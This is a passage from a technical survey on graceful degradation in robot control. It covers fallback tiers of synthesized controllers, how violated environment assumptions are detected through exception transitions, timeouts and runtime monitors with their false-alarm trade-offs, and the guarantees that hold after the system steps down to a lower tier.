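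| Maximal controller | Yes | Not in general | Yes, for safety goals |

GR(1) is most useful when the designer doesn't know a suitable deadline or when the deadline is long. For a short deadline, backward propagation takes considerably less computation. This comparison is based on the known properties of the algorithms, since the 2014 experiments tested feasibility, not speed.

A GR(1) controller must also store which of its liveness goals to pursue next. *Decomposing GR(1) Games with Singleton Liveness Guarantees for Efficient Synthesis* (2017) builds the controller from a counter and one strategy per goal. The controller pursues the goals in order and returns to the first after reaching the last.

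That construction also counts a controller as successful if it prevents the environment from meeting an assumption, as the robot does when it parks against a door. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) rules this out by requiring that the environment can still meet its liveness assumptions after any finite run. A designer who wants a tier to do useful work should prefer a solver that enforces this requirement or check the controller for such blocking.

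Relying on memory is risky when the model is wrong. If someone takes a product out of the robot's hand, a controller that tracks the product only through its own past actions still records it as carried. In the reactive planning version, the robot senses whether it is holding something, so it can cope with a dropped product or one that a person has placed in its hand. This suits the bottom tier, where a move can end anywhere and past moves give little information about the current state.

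Reactive planning also has limits, because some goals depend on what the robot has already done. In practice, step 2 of the procedure needs the complete state machine behind the lower controller, but some reactive planning tools output only a table of conditions and actions.

### More permissive controllers for liveness goals

No controller can contain every strategy for a typical liveness goal, but it can contain many. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) shows that in parity games, a general way of expressing liveness goals, a single controller can always cover the behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy, meaning one whose choices depend only on the current state. This result doesn't guarantee that the controller allows the trip to the parcel shelf, because the robot must sometimes go north and sometimes south at the junction, which takes memory.

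In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) instead measure how many transitions a controller blocks on average, and look for the one that blocks the fewest. Such a controller may still block the one transition that the next tier needs.

For tasks that end, such as reaching the charger once, Zhu and De Giacomo represent every successful strategy with two controllers and a switching rule. The first controller permits any action that keeps the goal achievable, including waiting. The second permits only actions that bring the goal closer. The system must eventually switch from the first to the second. Computing the pair takes little more effort than computing a single strategy.

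For goals that recur for ever, Anand and colleagues describe a large set of strategies by a template, which consists of up to three kinds of rule about transitions:

- Never take these transitions.
- Take these transitions only finitely often.
- If you keep returning to a place where one of these transitions starts, keep taking at least one of them.

In the charger example, a rule of the last kind would be "if the robot keeps returning to the junction, it must keep going south". This allows any finite number of trips to the shelf between charger visits. Tier 2 can add a similar rule about going north, and a robot that alternates between the two directions satisfies both.

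Templates still leave out some strategies. In an example from the paper, the system must visit a place d again and again. It can go there directly or through a place b, from which the environment may send it on to d or back to where it came from. Suppose the system always tries b first and goes directly only if the environment sends it back. This strategy succeeds, but the template excludes it. The template requires the system to keep taking the direct route, which the system never does if the environment always sends it on from b to d.

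A method based on templates is therefore incomplete too, but this seems to matter little in practice. Anand and colleagues tested theirs on 1,400 games with several goals each, and in every game it found all the states from which the system could win. When they added the goals one at a time, it was much faster than an existing solver on games with many goals. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) extends the approach to environments that involve chance.

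These experiments added goals but kept the same environment model, whereas a fallback hierarchy also changes the model at each tier. Templates would also require a change to the bottom-up procedure. Removing actions cannot enforce "keep going south" because no single step breaks that rule, so the rule has to become part of the upper tier's goal.

The handover would be simple. No finite history can break the rule, so tier 1's controller can take over in any state from which it can still achieve its goal. The upper controller only has to stay within this set of states, which resembles the recoverable region in runtime assurance.

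### Solving all the tiers together

Another way to avoid incompleteness is to compute the strategies for all the goals at once. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* does this for ranked goals in a single environment model. It produces a single strategy, so there is no handover that could fail. The computing time grows with the square of the number of goals, but it can grow doubly exponentially with their length.

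*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for achieving as many goals as possible when the system cannot guarantee all of them. The designer has to decide what "as many as possible" means. For example, a robot might be able to guarantee either a visit to one particular room or visits to two rooms without knowing in advance which two. The max-guarantee version would choose the first, and the max-observation version would choose the second. Both versions solved a large share of the benchmark problems within the time limit.

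Ciolek and colleagues keep a separate environment model for each tier but translate all the tiers into one planning problem. They also use a looser handover condition, in which a lower controller has to succeed only from the states where it might take over. In their example, a robot that crosses a row of cells starts at its base, and the lowest tier's goal is only to be at the base and not broken, even if scratched. They wrote that the 2014 condition cannot handle this case. The likely reason is that a controller for the lowest goal has already succeeded at the start, so it does not have to permit the crossing.

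Their method finds a compatible set of controllers whenever one exists. In the example, the resulting plan never lets the robot run, since running might break it. The planner took about 600 seconds to solve this problem, even though it has only three tiers and three cells. It was the only planner they knew of that supported the kind of problem their translation produces, and they presented the example as a demonstration, not a test of performance. A version that ruled out moves from lower to higher tiers was about 30% faster in preliminary tests.

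## Detecting that an assumption has broken

A stack of compatible controllers is useful only if the system can tell when to leave the top one. D’Ippolito and colleagues defined two triggers for stepping down in the discrete framework, where the system observes separate events such as "pick-up failed". The triggers are an event that the current model doesn't allow and a sensed state that contradicts the model.

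The software detects a broken assumption by elimination. For each active tier, it keeps a list of the states the system could be in under that tier's model. When an event occurs, the software crosses out every state in which the event is impossible and updates the rest to reflect the event. Suppose a robot that moves among three places could be in the middle or in the east, and it succeeds in picking something up. In the top tier's model, a pick-up succeeds only in the east, so the list shrinks to "east". If the list had contained only "middle", the success would have emptied it, which would mean that the model is wrong.

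The second trigger detects changes that don't generate an event, such as someone taking a product out of the robot's hand. Each state in the model has labels such as "holding a product", and the software rules out states whose labels don't match the sensor readings. The software reads the sensors first, then checks for a new event, and chooses an action only if there is no new event.

### Exception transitions

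In their 2015 implementation, D'Ippolito and colleagues built the first trigger into the controllers. After synthesizing a controller, their tool completes it as follows:

1. For each state where the controller is waiting for an event, find the observable events that have no transition there.
2. Add a transition for each of these events, leading to a single exception state.
3. Give the exception state one outgoing transition, the exception marker, which identifies the tier.

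The added transitions are necessary because the controllers run side by side. If the top controller had no transition for "arrive in region 3", the combined machine would rule out the event, even though the real robot could still arrive there. With the added transitions, the machine can follow the event into the exception state. The only step available there is the marker, and the software disables that tier when it reaches the marker.

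For the robot that surveys a city, the assumptions break one tier at a time. In the tier 4 model, region 1 always gives reward 1, so getting reward 2 there triggers the marker for tier 4. The tier 3 model allows five such misses in a row, and a sixth consecutive miss disables tier 3. Tier 2 allows any number of misses but assumes reliable movement, so it is disabled when the robot sets off for region 1 and arrives in region 3.

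### Assumptions that no observation can refute

A broken liveness assumption, such as "the part will eventually arrive", never triggers a step down. In an example from *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, a robot shares a grid with a moving obstacle and can complete its task if the obstacle always eventually frees certain cells. If the obstacle stops there permanently, the robot can wait forever without observing anything that contradicts its model.

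*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a controller from a GR(1) tool such as slugs must still meet its safety guarantees when only a liveness assumption fails, although the robot may stop making progress.

The remedy is a deadline or a maximum number of attempts, such as the survey robot's limit of five misses. D'Ippolito and colleagues reasoned that if each visit has a 50% chance of giving the right reward, the chance of four misses in a row is about 6%.

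Bad luck can still break the limit while the original assumption remains true. With a limit of five misses in a row and a 50% chance of reward per visit, the first run of six misses comes after 126 visits on average. Raising the limit to ten would delay the first false step down to about 4,100 visits on average. But if region 1 stopped giving the reward altogether, the robot would make eleven useless visits before stepping down, instead of six.

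### When the controller and the environment wait for each other

Both triggers depend on observing an event, but D'Ippolito and colleagues described a deadlock in which nothing happens because the controller and the environment are each waiting for the other to act.

For example, a warehouse robot requests an item from a storage slot. In the tier 3 model, the slot always responds, so the controller waits for the event "item released". But the slot has just restarted and lost the request, and it will do nothing until the robot sends another. The tier 3 controller doesn't send one, because in its model the item is already on its way. The list of possible states never changes, and the robot stays at the slot indefinitely.

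A timeout resolves this by turning silence into an event:

1. A timer starts when the controller begins to wait.
2. If nothing happens within, say, 30 seconds, the timer produces the event "timeout".
3. The tier 3 model doesn't allow a timeout at this point, so the event leads to the exception state and disables tier 3.
4. The tier 2 model does allow it, and the tier 2 controller can repeat the request or go to another slot.

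If tier 2 had no transition for the timeout either, the system would step down further to a tier whose controller can act. The designer has to choose a waiting time longer than any normal delay, or the system will treat a slow slot as broken.

This kind of timer detects a broken assumption only when responses stop. In the survey example, region 1 keeps responding with the wrong reward, so a timer that restarts at every event would never run out. Detecting the problem there requires the count of attempts.

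### The delay before the first visible sign

A safety assumption can also fail long before anything reveals it. D'Ippolito and colleagues used a model checker to find runs in which the three-place robot loses tier 3. In one of them, the robot tries to move east twice, but slips both times and stays in the west, where it started. It has no location sensor, so according to the tier 3 model it is now in the east, where a pick-up must succeed. The software disables tier 3 only when the robot tries a pick-up and fails, two actions after the first slip broke the assumption.

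The system then continues at tier 2, although tier 2's assumption that a move east from the west reaches at least the middle has also failed. The robot tried to pick up in the west, which tier 2 is supposed to prevent. But the pick-up would also have failed if the robot had been stuck in the middle, so the observations still fit the tier 2 model. The assumptions of the current functional level may therefore already be false.

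The delay depends on when the controller next does something whose result differs between the models. A designer can shorten it by adding a sensor, here one for location, or by having the controller run a quick test occasionally. Tests take time, and a test action must be safe in the lower tiers' models as well.

### Operational-domain monitors and anomaly detectors

The discussion so far has assumed that events are reported correctly, but a robot often detects them with cameras and learned perception, which can make mistakes. The humanoid robot in the 2015 experiments had to recognise coloured balls as its rewards and work out its location from landmarks. If such a robot misreads the colour of a ball, it may step down although its assumptions still hold, or stay at a tier whose assumption has failed.

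Many assumptions about perception have no clear moment of failure. Fog thickens gradually, and a camera image doesn't contradict a model the way a failed attempt to pick up an object does. A monitor therefore typically computes a score and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguished three kinds of monitor and tested one of each on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

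- **Operational-domain monitors** check whether conditions are within the limits the designers specified. The one in the test compared the aircraft's position and attitude with a standard approach path.
- **Out-of-distribution monitors**, or anomaly detectors, check whether an input resembles the training data. This one measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image.
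- **Model-scope monitors** look for signs that the network itself is making a mistake. This one compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections.

The network made an error on about 20% of the 2,212 test images. The percentages below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | 23% | 20% |
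| Out of distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Model scope | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The monitors mostly caught different errors, which is a good reason to combine them, but their false alarms also added up. On artificially degraded images, the anomaly detector did much better at catching errors. With medium blur it caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image, including the 58% the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues concluded that the monitors left the system available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

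An operational-domain monitor is useful in a fallback hierarchy because it can act early. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, describe monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce a vehicle's functions before its performance becomes unsafe. Such a monitor still depends on its own sensors. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) suggests tracking how often an automated truck's snowfall detector misses snow in service.

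*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a learned model only approximates its operational design domain, so a system can stay within that domain and still meet conditions the model doesn't cover adequately.

### A learned failure detector for taxiing

A vision-based system can fail on familiar images and stay safe on unusual ones. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) trained a detector to recognise images that lead to a failure of the whole system. In their simulation, a neural network steers a taxiing Cessna by using camera images to estimate its heading and distance from the centreline, and the system fails if the aircraft leaves the runway.

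They computed the set of positions and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds, for different times of day and cloud conditions. They then labelled 240,000 images by whether the aircraft's state was in that set, and trained a classifier on them. The training images came from three runways in the morning and at night. The test images were all from the evening and included two new runways.

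The researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction. They ran the classifier on unsafe images that it hadn't trained on, and chose a threshold at which it flagged at least 99.5% of them. If later images come from the same conditions, each unsafe one has at least a 99.5% chance of triggering an alarm. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms.

| Threshold | Unsafe images caught | All images classified correctly |
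|---|---|---|
| Default | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Set by conformal prediction | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Reset with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

The results behind these averages differed greatly between runways. At KSFO, one of the two new runways, the second threshold caught 99.9% of unsafe images in clear weather, but only 72% of all classifications were correct. Nearly all of the other 28% must have been false alarms. The detector also missed some failures caused by yellow lines on a test runway, because no training runway had such lines, and it was less reliable for states close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

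Chakraborty and colleagues compared their labels with simpler ones based on errors in the network's position estimates. The aircraft recovered from some large errors, but some small errors grew until it left the runway. The researchers also tried five copies of the network and treated disagreement between them as a warning, but in some dangerous states all five gave the same wrong answer.

When the detector raised an alarm, a simple fallback slowed the aircraft slightly and repeated this until the images looked safe again or the aircraft stopped. The share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%.

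### Why rare false alarms add up

A monitor that runs continuously can raise many false alarms even if each check is rarely wrong. If it makes 10 checks a second, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, it will raise a false alarm every 1,000 seconds on average, or about 29 times in an eight-hour shift. If a real violation happens once per shift and the monitor always catches it, about 29 of every 30 alarms are false.

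Each false alarm reduces service until the system steps back up, and frequent false alarms can cause repeated switching. An attacker might also trigger alarms deliberately. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets more real violations go undetected. As an illustration, suppose the score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 in normal operation and on 4 during a violation.

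| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Chance that a single check misses a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 100 seconds | 18% |
| 3.72 | 17 minutes | 39% |
| 4.26 | 2.8 hours | 60% |
| 4.75 | 28 hours | 77% |

Higher thresholds mainly make the monitor miss short violations, because it has many chances to detect long ones. If a violation lasts for two checks and the checks are independent, the monitor misses it 15% of the time at a threshold of 3.72 and 60% of the time at 4.75.

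Another option is to use a lower threshold but require several alarms in a row. With a threshold of 2.33, a single check gives a false alarm 1% of the time, and three false alarms in a row would occur about once in a million. The monitor would still catch 87% of violations within their first three checks, but it would miss every violation shorter than three checks. The calculation also again assumes that checks are independent. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so if low sun causes one false alarm, it will probably cause many in a row.

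### When acting on an alarm is worthwhile

Recent studies of learned robot controllers usually count alarms per attempt at a task, so their percentages can't be compared with the per-check rates above. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a detector called Sentinel caught 96% of failures, with 14% false alarms. Sentinel combines two monitors and raises an alarm when either does, which increases both percentages.

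Counting false alarms requires knowing what would have happened without the intervention. In the hardware tests reported in *Standing Tall* (2025), a two-legged robot started its recovery routine whenever its monitor predicted a fall, so the false-alarm rate remained unknown.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to save the state of a robot arm at many points during each attempt, then restore it and try different responses. One of its monitors raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. This monitor was set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate on new attempts was 7.25%. The monitor caught 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220, which was usually too late to save the attempt. Only half of the failed attempts ever reached a point from which a scripted recovery was likely to succeed, and the last such point came at a median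 of step 64.

The robot could still save time by giving up early and starting again. If p is the share of attempts that fail, this pays off only when the false-alarm rate is below

p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failure) / (cost of a false alarm).

In this test, 13.7% of attempts failed. Detection saved the equivalent of about 0.08 resets per failure on average, while each false alarm wasted about 1.24, so the detector gave a net saving only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 1%. Even if it had recognised every failure at the first step, that limit would have been only about 3%.

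Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the overhead to between a third and a thirteenth of its level with a reset. Even then, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening in the two main tests. One did do better in a test where 34% of attempts failed, as expected from the formula. These figures apply to failures that only waste time, since every failed attempt ran out of steps. If a missed violation could injure someone, the benefit of preventing each failure would be far larger, and many more false alarms would be acceptable.

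*MOON* (2026), a study of simulated robots that follow route instructions, found a more favourable balance of benefit and harm. On one benchmark, its monitor missed 44% of failures and gave false alarms on 13% of successful runs, against a target of 10%. Alarms came a median of 13 steps after the robot had left its route. The recovery routine rescued 44% of the failing runs in which it intervened and ruined 45% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. It still rescued more runs than it ruined, because 71% of the runs with alarms were failing.

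Better detection can't make up for a weak fallback. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 simulated trips that failed despite its monitor. Detection was late or absent in nine of them, but in all 30 the fallback activated and couldn't save the trip.

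## Stepping down, and what is guaranteed afterwards

When an event contradicts the current tier's model, the software steps down by lowering one number, the functional level, and taking the next action from a lower controller. It doesn't need to compute a new plan, because every lower controller has been tracking the run from the start.

### The runtime loop

The software keeps a record of three things: the environment models M₀ to Mₙ, each with the set of states the system might be in; the controllers C₀ to Cₙ, each with its current state; and the functional level q. D’Ippolito and colleagues run this loop on the record:

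1. Read the sensors and update the record with the readings.
2. Check for a new event. If there is one, update the record with it and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise choose an action that C_q permits, carry it out, update the record with it, and return to step 1.

All three steps use the same update. Given a reading, event or action x, it works as follows:

1. Find the largest number q′, no greater than q, such that M_q′ can follow x.
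2. Move the models and controllers of tiers 0 to q′ forward by x.
3. Leave the tiers above q′ as they were, and set q to q′.

If x is an event, "can follow" means that x is possible in at least one of the states the system might be in, since the software can rule out the other states once x occurs. If x is one of the system's own actions, it has to be possible in all of those states, because the system doesn't know which one it is in.

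Suppose a warehouse robot is working at tier 3 and the slot in front of it jams. M₃ has no transition for a jam, but M₂ does, so q drops to 2. C₂ has advanced with every earlier action, so its current state already reflects that the robot is at this slot with two products in its bag. On the next pass through the loop, C₂ chooses the robot's action. M₃ stays in the state it had before the jam, which causes some trouble when the system later tries to step back up.

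Choosing the highest model that fits gives up as little as possible, but it can leave the system with a goal it can't achieve. In the corridor example of Ciolek and colleagues, the top goal is to reach the far cell without a scratch, and a new scratch contradicts the top model. But if the robot is already scratched when it starts, being scratched after a move contradicts nothing. The robot then stays at the top tier as long as walking keeps moving it forward, even though it can't meet that tier's goal. The planning problem therefore has no solution unless the designer drops "without a scratch" from the top goal.

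The framework also allows branched hierarchies, where two models may both fit but neither ranks above the other. The system then has to guess which one to use. If a later event refutes the guess, the system has to step down again, because the method has no way to move sideways to the other branch.

### The degradation theorem

The guarantee applies to one run at a time. A run π is the infinite sequence of actions, events and sensor readings that the system and its real environment produce together. The record is valid if three things are true for every tier i up to q: C_i achieves the goal G_i in M_i, every lower model simulates M_i, and every lower controller simulates C_i. The theorem is then:

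*If the loop starts from a valid record with functional level q, and M_i allows the run π for some i from 0 to q, then π satisfies all the goals G₀, G₁, …, G_i.*

(The main text of the 2014 paper has i < q and its appendix has i ≤ q. The appendix version must be the intended one, since the other would promise nothing about the top tier even when every assumption holds.)

D’Ippolito and colleagues give only a sketch of the proof, which goes roughly like this:

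1. Each update leaves the record valid. It removes tiers from the top and moves the remaining ones forward together, and the simulation relations survive this.
2. The functional level never falls below i. M_i can follow everything in π, and the update never goes lower than the highest model that can follow x.
3. The acting controller therefore always belongs to tier i or higher. It takes only actions that C_i and all the controllers below C_i permit.
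4. So for each j from 0 to i, π is a run that C_j could have produced in M_j. C_j achieves G_j in that model, so π satisfies G_j.

The lower goals hold for the whole run, including the part before the switch. If tier 1's goal is never to pick anything up with full hands, the robot also meets that goal while tier 3 is active. Ciolek and colleagues' looser handover condition covers only the part after the switch.

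The theorem's guarantee also depends only on what the environment does during the run. A warehouse whose slots sometimes jam still achieves the tier 3 goal in any run where no slot jams.

However, the software can't determine the right value of i while the system is running, because i depends on the rest of the run. The functional level is only an upper limit on i, so a robot at level 3 might be in a run that will turn out to fit only M₁.

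A planner could also cause a step down deliberately to get an easier goal. Standard planning methods for uncertain actions often assume that if the system repeats an action forever, every possible outcome eventually occurs. Ciolek and colleagues point out that a plan could then repeat an action until it fails and the system drops to a tier with an easier goal. They prevent this by marking the lower tiers' outcomes as ones the planner must prepare for but cannot count on.

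### Conditions for the theorem

The record must be valid at the start, which requires correctly computed controllers and, for each model, a list of possible states that includes the real one. A robot switched on in the wrong room may follow its model for some time before it observes anything that contradicts the model.

Sensing must also be correct, because the theorem applies to the run that the software records. If the camera mistakes one reward for another, the theorem still holds for the recorded run but may not hold for what actually happened.

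When a goal refers to hidden facts, the robot's real movements have to fit the model, including the parts it cannot see. The three-place robot's failed pick-up in the west broke the tier 2 goal even though its observations still fitted the tier 2 model.

The loop also has to be fast. It checks for events before it acts, and the world can change in between. If a slot jams just after the check, the robot acts on outdated information. The proof does not account for this gap. D'Ippolito and colleagues rely on the synchronous hypothesis, a common assumption in reactive system design that the software always reacts quickly enough not to hold up its environment. They consider it reasonable because the updates take little computation. Computing new controllers is slow, so a separate process does that and locks the record only briefly.

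*Synthesis of Run-To-Completion Controllers for Discrete Event Systems* (2020) uses a different timing assumption. In the usual setting, the environment chooses what happens next from its own events and the actions the controller offers. This worst case is so pessimistic in many applications that designers have to add timing assumptions by hand. In the run-to-completion setting, the controller and the environment take turns, and each can complete a whole sequence of steps in its turn. Neither can keep the other waiting forever, and the controller must not interrupt the environment's turn. A designer who used this for a fallback hierarchy would still need a reason to think the real environment waits for its turn.

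The environment must also never block an action. The robot must always be able to execute the command "move east", even if it doesn't move as a result. The theorem therefore allows for slipping wheels, but not for a motor that rejects the command, unless the designer models the rejection as one possible result of the command.

Finally, the theorem covers only infinite runs, which liveness goals require. D'Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing if the environment can end the run. This can happen through a flat battery, or through the deadlock in which both sides wait for each other, which a timeout resolves.

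For safety goals, the guarantee is stronger than the theorem suggests. Suppose a robot has followed M₁ and C₁ until its battery dies. The controller never reaches a dead end in its model, so the model contains some infinite continuation of this run, and that continuation satisfies the safety goal. If the robot had violated the goal before its battery died, every continuation would violate it too. The robot therefore met its safety goal for as long as it ran.

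### The survey robot

The most detailed published example, from the 2015 paper by D'Ippolito and colleagues, is a robot that surveys five regions of a city. The robot starts at its base in region 5 and may receive a reward or suffer damage in each region it visits.

| Tier | What the model assumes | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Movement is reliable, and each region always gives the same result. Region 1 gives reward 1. | Collect reward 1 and at least one of rewards 2 and 3, again and again |
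| 3 | Movement is reliable. Region 1 may give reward 2 instead, but the robot never gets more than five other rewards before reward 1. | Collect reward 1 and be back at base within seven actions, every time |
| 2 | Movement is reliable. If the robot keeps visiting region 1, it keeps getting reward 1, with no limit on the misses in between. | Collect reward 1 again and again, and visit the base again and again |
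| 1 | The robot may arrive in a region next to the one it was heading for. Each region gives one of the results on its list. | Never suffer damage 2 |

The seven actions in tier 3 are exactly enough for the worst case its model allows: five failed visits to region 1, a sixth that succeeds, and the trip back to base.

The combined state machine already contains the steps down, so the software only has to follow it while the robot runs. The machine has 2,427 states, and the laptop computed it in 2,951 milliseconds.

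D'Ippolito and colleagues printed a run in which the robot loses all four tiers, one after another:

| What happens | Tier lost | Goals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The robot goes from the base to region 1 and gets reward 2. | 4 | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| It goes to region 1 five more times and gets reward 2 every time. | 3 | Tiers 1 and 2 |
| It sets off for region 1 again but arrives in region 3. | 2 | Tier 1 |
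| It gets reward 3, goes to region 2 and suffers damage 2. | 1 | None |

The second row depends on the controllers running side by side. Tier 3 allows five misses, and the robot missed only five times after tier 4 had failed. But the tier 3 controller was already counting when the first miss occurred, so the last of these five was the sixth in total. (The paper's prose describes the limit as getting reward 1 "within 5 attempts", but its model and its printed run both allow five failures and break on the sixth.)

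A robot with only the tier 4 controller would have lost its guarantee on the first visit. With the stack, the robot kept a useful guarantee for seven more trips. Real runs can be less orderly. If the first trip had gone to region 2 and caused damage 2, the robot would have lost every tier at once.

In the last row, only the damage itself contradicts the tier 1 model, so the system can't detect that its last assumption was wrong until it has missed the goal. This is always a risk when the safety goal is to avoid a single harmful event and the robot can't observe anything that precedes that event.

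### How often the bounded-failure assumption breaks

The limit of five failures in tier 3 is a bet about probabilities. Suppose each visit to region 1 gives reward 1 with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and the robot keeps going back until it gets it. A round breaks the limit if the first six visits all miss, which has a probability of

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

Over 100 independent rounds, the probability of at least one break is

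1 − (1 − 0.5⁶)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 79%.

So the robot will probably have to leave tier 3 at some point in 100 rounds through bad luck alone. If the probability of success per visit is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the chance of this falls to about 7%.

The designer can also allow more failures. To keep the chance of a break below 1% over 100 rounds at a success probability of 0.5, the model would have to allow 13 failures. The worst case would then be 14 visits and a trip home, so tier 3 could guarantee the reward only within 15 actions, about twice as many as before.

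These calculations are slightly optimistic about the printed model. Its counter goes up whenever the robot collects any reward other than reward 1, anywhere in the city. If the robot collects two such rewards before it first visits region 1, only three misses are left.

### The demonstration on a humanoid robot

D'Ippolito and colleagues also ran a similar stack on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in an office. When the robot reached a region, someone showed it a coloured ball that stood for a reward or for damage. At first the balls matched what the top tier expected, but later they signalled more damage than its model allowed. The robot then stepped down to the lower tier and immediately went to look for a repair, as that tier's goal required.

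The evidence for this is a video. The paper doesn't report how many runs there were, how long the switch took, how often the robot misread a ball or got its location wrong, or how a robot with a single controller would have done. The experimenters also chose a violation that the lower tier was designed for.

The demonstration shows that the loop can run on real hardware, on top of existing software that handles balance and localisation. They had also used their tools with a small drone and a robotic arm, but give no results for those.

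### How much is lost at each step

The theorem covers only whether the system meets each goal. It doesn't measure how much worse tier 2 is than tier 3.

The gap between tiers 3 and 2 is large for the survey robot. Tier 3 guarantees the reward within seven actions, while tier 2 guarantees only that it arrives eventually. D'Ippolito and colleagues added tier 3 because they considered "eventually" too weak for a robot with a limited power supply. At tier 2, the robot could run out of power before it collects anything. An intermediate tier with a limit of 15 actions would make this step smaller, but it would require another model and another controller.

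*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) describes software that weakens requirements by a measured amount. In its example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline must regain sight of it within 5 seconds of losing it. In murky water, the software can relax this limit to 15 seconds. If a thruster fails, the software can lower the required thrust from 100 newtons to 50.

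They write the requirements in signal temporal logic, which gives each one a score for how far the system is from violating it. For the requirement that a drone's altitude h(t) stays above 5 metres, the score is

ρ = min over t of (h(t) − 5).

If the drone sinks to 4.2 metres, the score is −0.8. While the system runs, the software uses a model to predict the effects of its actions and looks for the smallest weakening of the requirements that would let it satisfy them. In the underwater vehicle case study, this came closer to satisfying the requirements than an existing adaptation framework did.

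This method quantifies the loss, but it changes only the numbers in a requirement, such as turning 5 seconds into 15. A fallback hierarchy can change the goal itself, for example from "keep delivering orders" to "keep moving supplies into storage". The two methods could work together, with the numbers changing within a tier and the goal changing between tiers.

Comparing goals of different kinds is harder. Georgescu and colleagues note that there is no simple way to score the quality of a specification. One existing measure correctly orders two specifications when one is strictly weaker than the other, but nobody has shown that it reflects the size of the difference between them. Their own method treats two sets of guarantees as equally good when they are equally strong logically, because choosing between them takes information that the logic doesn't contain and the system's owner would have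 to supply. A large industrial specification may have too many guarantees for the owner to rank sensibly.

### The moment of the switch

An action is a single step in the theorem, but on a real robot the command "go to region 1" starts a continuous movement. *Hybrid Control from Scratch* (2020) describes the layer that translates each discrete command into a reference signal for the feedback controllers that move the robot. The theorem doesn't cover this layer. If the software switches controllers while an arm is swinging or a leg is in the air, the new controller's first command may be correct in its model and still make the robot fall over.

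The survey robot avoids this problem because all four violations in its printed run occur after it has arrived somewhere, but a dropped load or a timeout can happen during a movement.

The conditions for a safe switch can be strict. Liu, Corcodel and Zhao (2026), in *ELEVATE*, built a four-legged robot with an arm that rears up against a wall to reach high shelves. It uses separate learned controllers for walking, standing against the wall, reaching from there and climbing down. These controllers are stages of one task, not fallback tiers, but they also have to take over from one another on a moving body. In one of the five versions they built, the software allowed a switch only under these conditions:

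| Switch | What has to be true | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| From walking to standing against the wall | The wall is 0.12 to 0.20 m ahead, the robot faces it to within 0.10 radians (about 6°), the base has stopped, and the arm is in its home position | 1.0 s |
| From standing against the wall to reaching | Every joint is moving at less than 1.5 radians per second | 0.5 s |
| From reaching to climbing down | The arm has stopped and is in its home position, the stance is steady, and every joint is moving at less than 1.5 radians per second | 0.5 s |
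| From climbing down to walking | The body tilts by at most 0.20 radians, and every joint is moving at less than 1.0 radian per second | 0.3 s |

If the conditions aren't met, the software rejects the switch and the current controller keeps running. In tests, it blocked the robot from switching directly from standing against the wall to walking. The robot had to climb down first, and the walking controller took over 0.8 to 1.0 seconds after the descent began.

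Strict conditions can also prevent a switch that the robot needs. In one of 50 simulated attempts to put an object on a shelf, the robot's heading was just outside the limit, so it never reared up and was still holding the object when the attempt ended.

A fallback hierarchy can't simply copy this rule. When Liu and colleagues' software rejects a switch, the current controller still suits the robot's situation. But if an assumption breaks, the current controller loses its guarantee, and the system runs without that guarantee while it waits for the joints to slow down.

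One solution is to switch immediately and let the lower tier handle settling. The lower model would track whether the robot is still moving, and the lower controller would have to hold the robot steady until an event signals that it has settled. The theorem then also covers the waiting period, as long as the model includes everything that can happen during it. It still wouldn't show that the robot can physically stay upright, which depends on the feedback controllers and needs to be tested on the hardware.

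Training can make the switch easier. Liu and colleagues started training each new controller from states that the previous controller had produced. A designer could train a fallback controller the same way, using states recorded when an assumption broke.

### After tier 1 has failed

Once the survey robot has suffered damage 2, only tier 0 is left, so the theorem still holds but promises nothing.

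Tier 0's controller permits every action, but the loop printed in the 2014 paper takes none at that level. The loop reads the sensors and acts only if the functional level is at least 1, so at level 0 the robot receives no new commands. A humanoid standing in an office would more or less stop, but a drone in the air would do whatever its autopilot does when commands stop arriving. The designer has to choose that behavior outside the hierarchy, for example by setting the autopilot to land.

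An idle loop also collects no new observations, so if conditions improve, the software has to plan its return to tier 1 from data that may be long out of date.

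## Stepping back up when the assumption holds again

A single event that contradicts the model is enough to make the system step down. Stepping back up is harder because the disabled tier has stopped tracking the run, and no single event can show that its assumption holds again.

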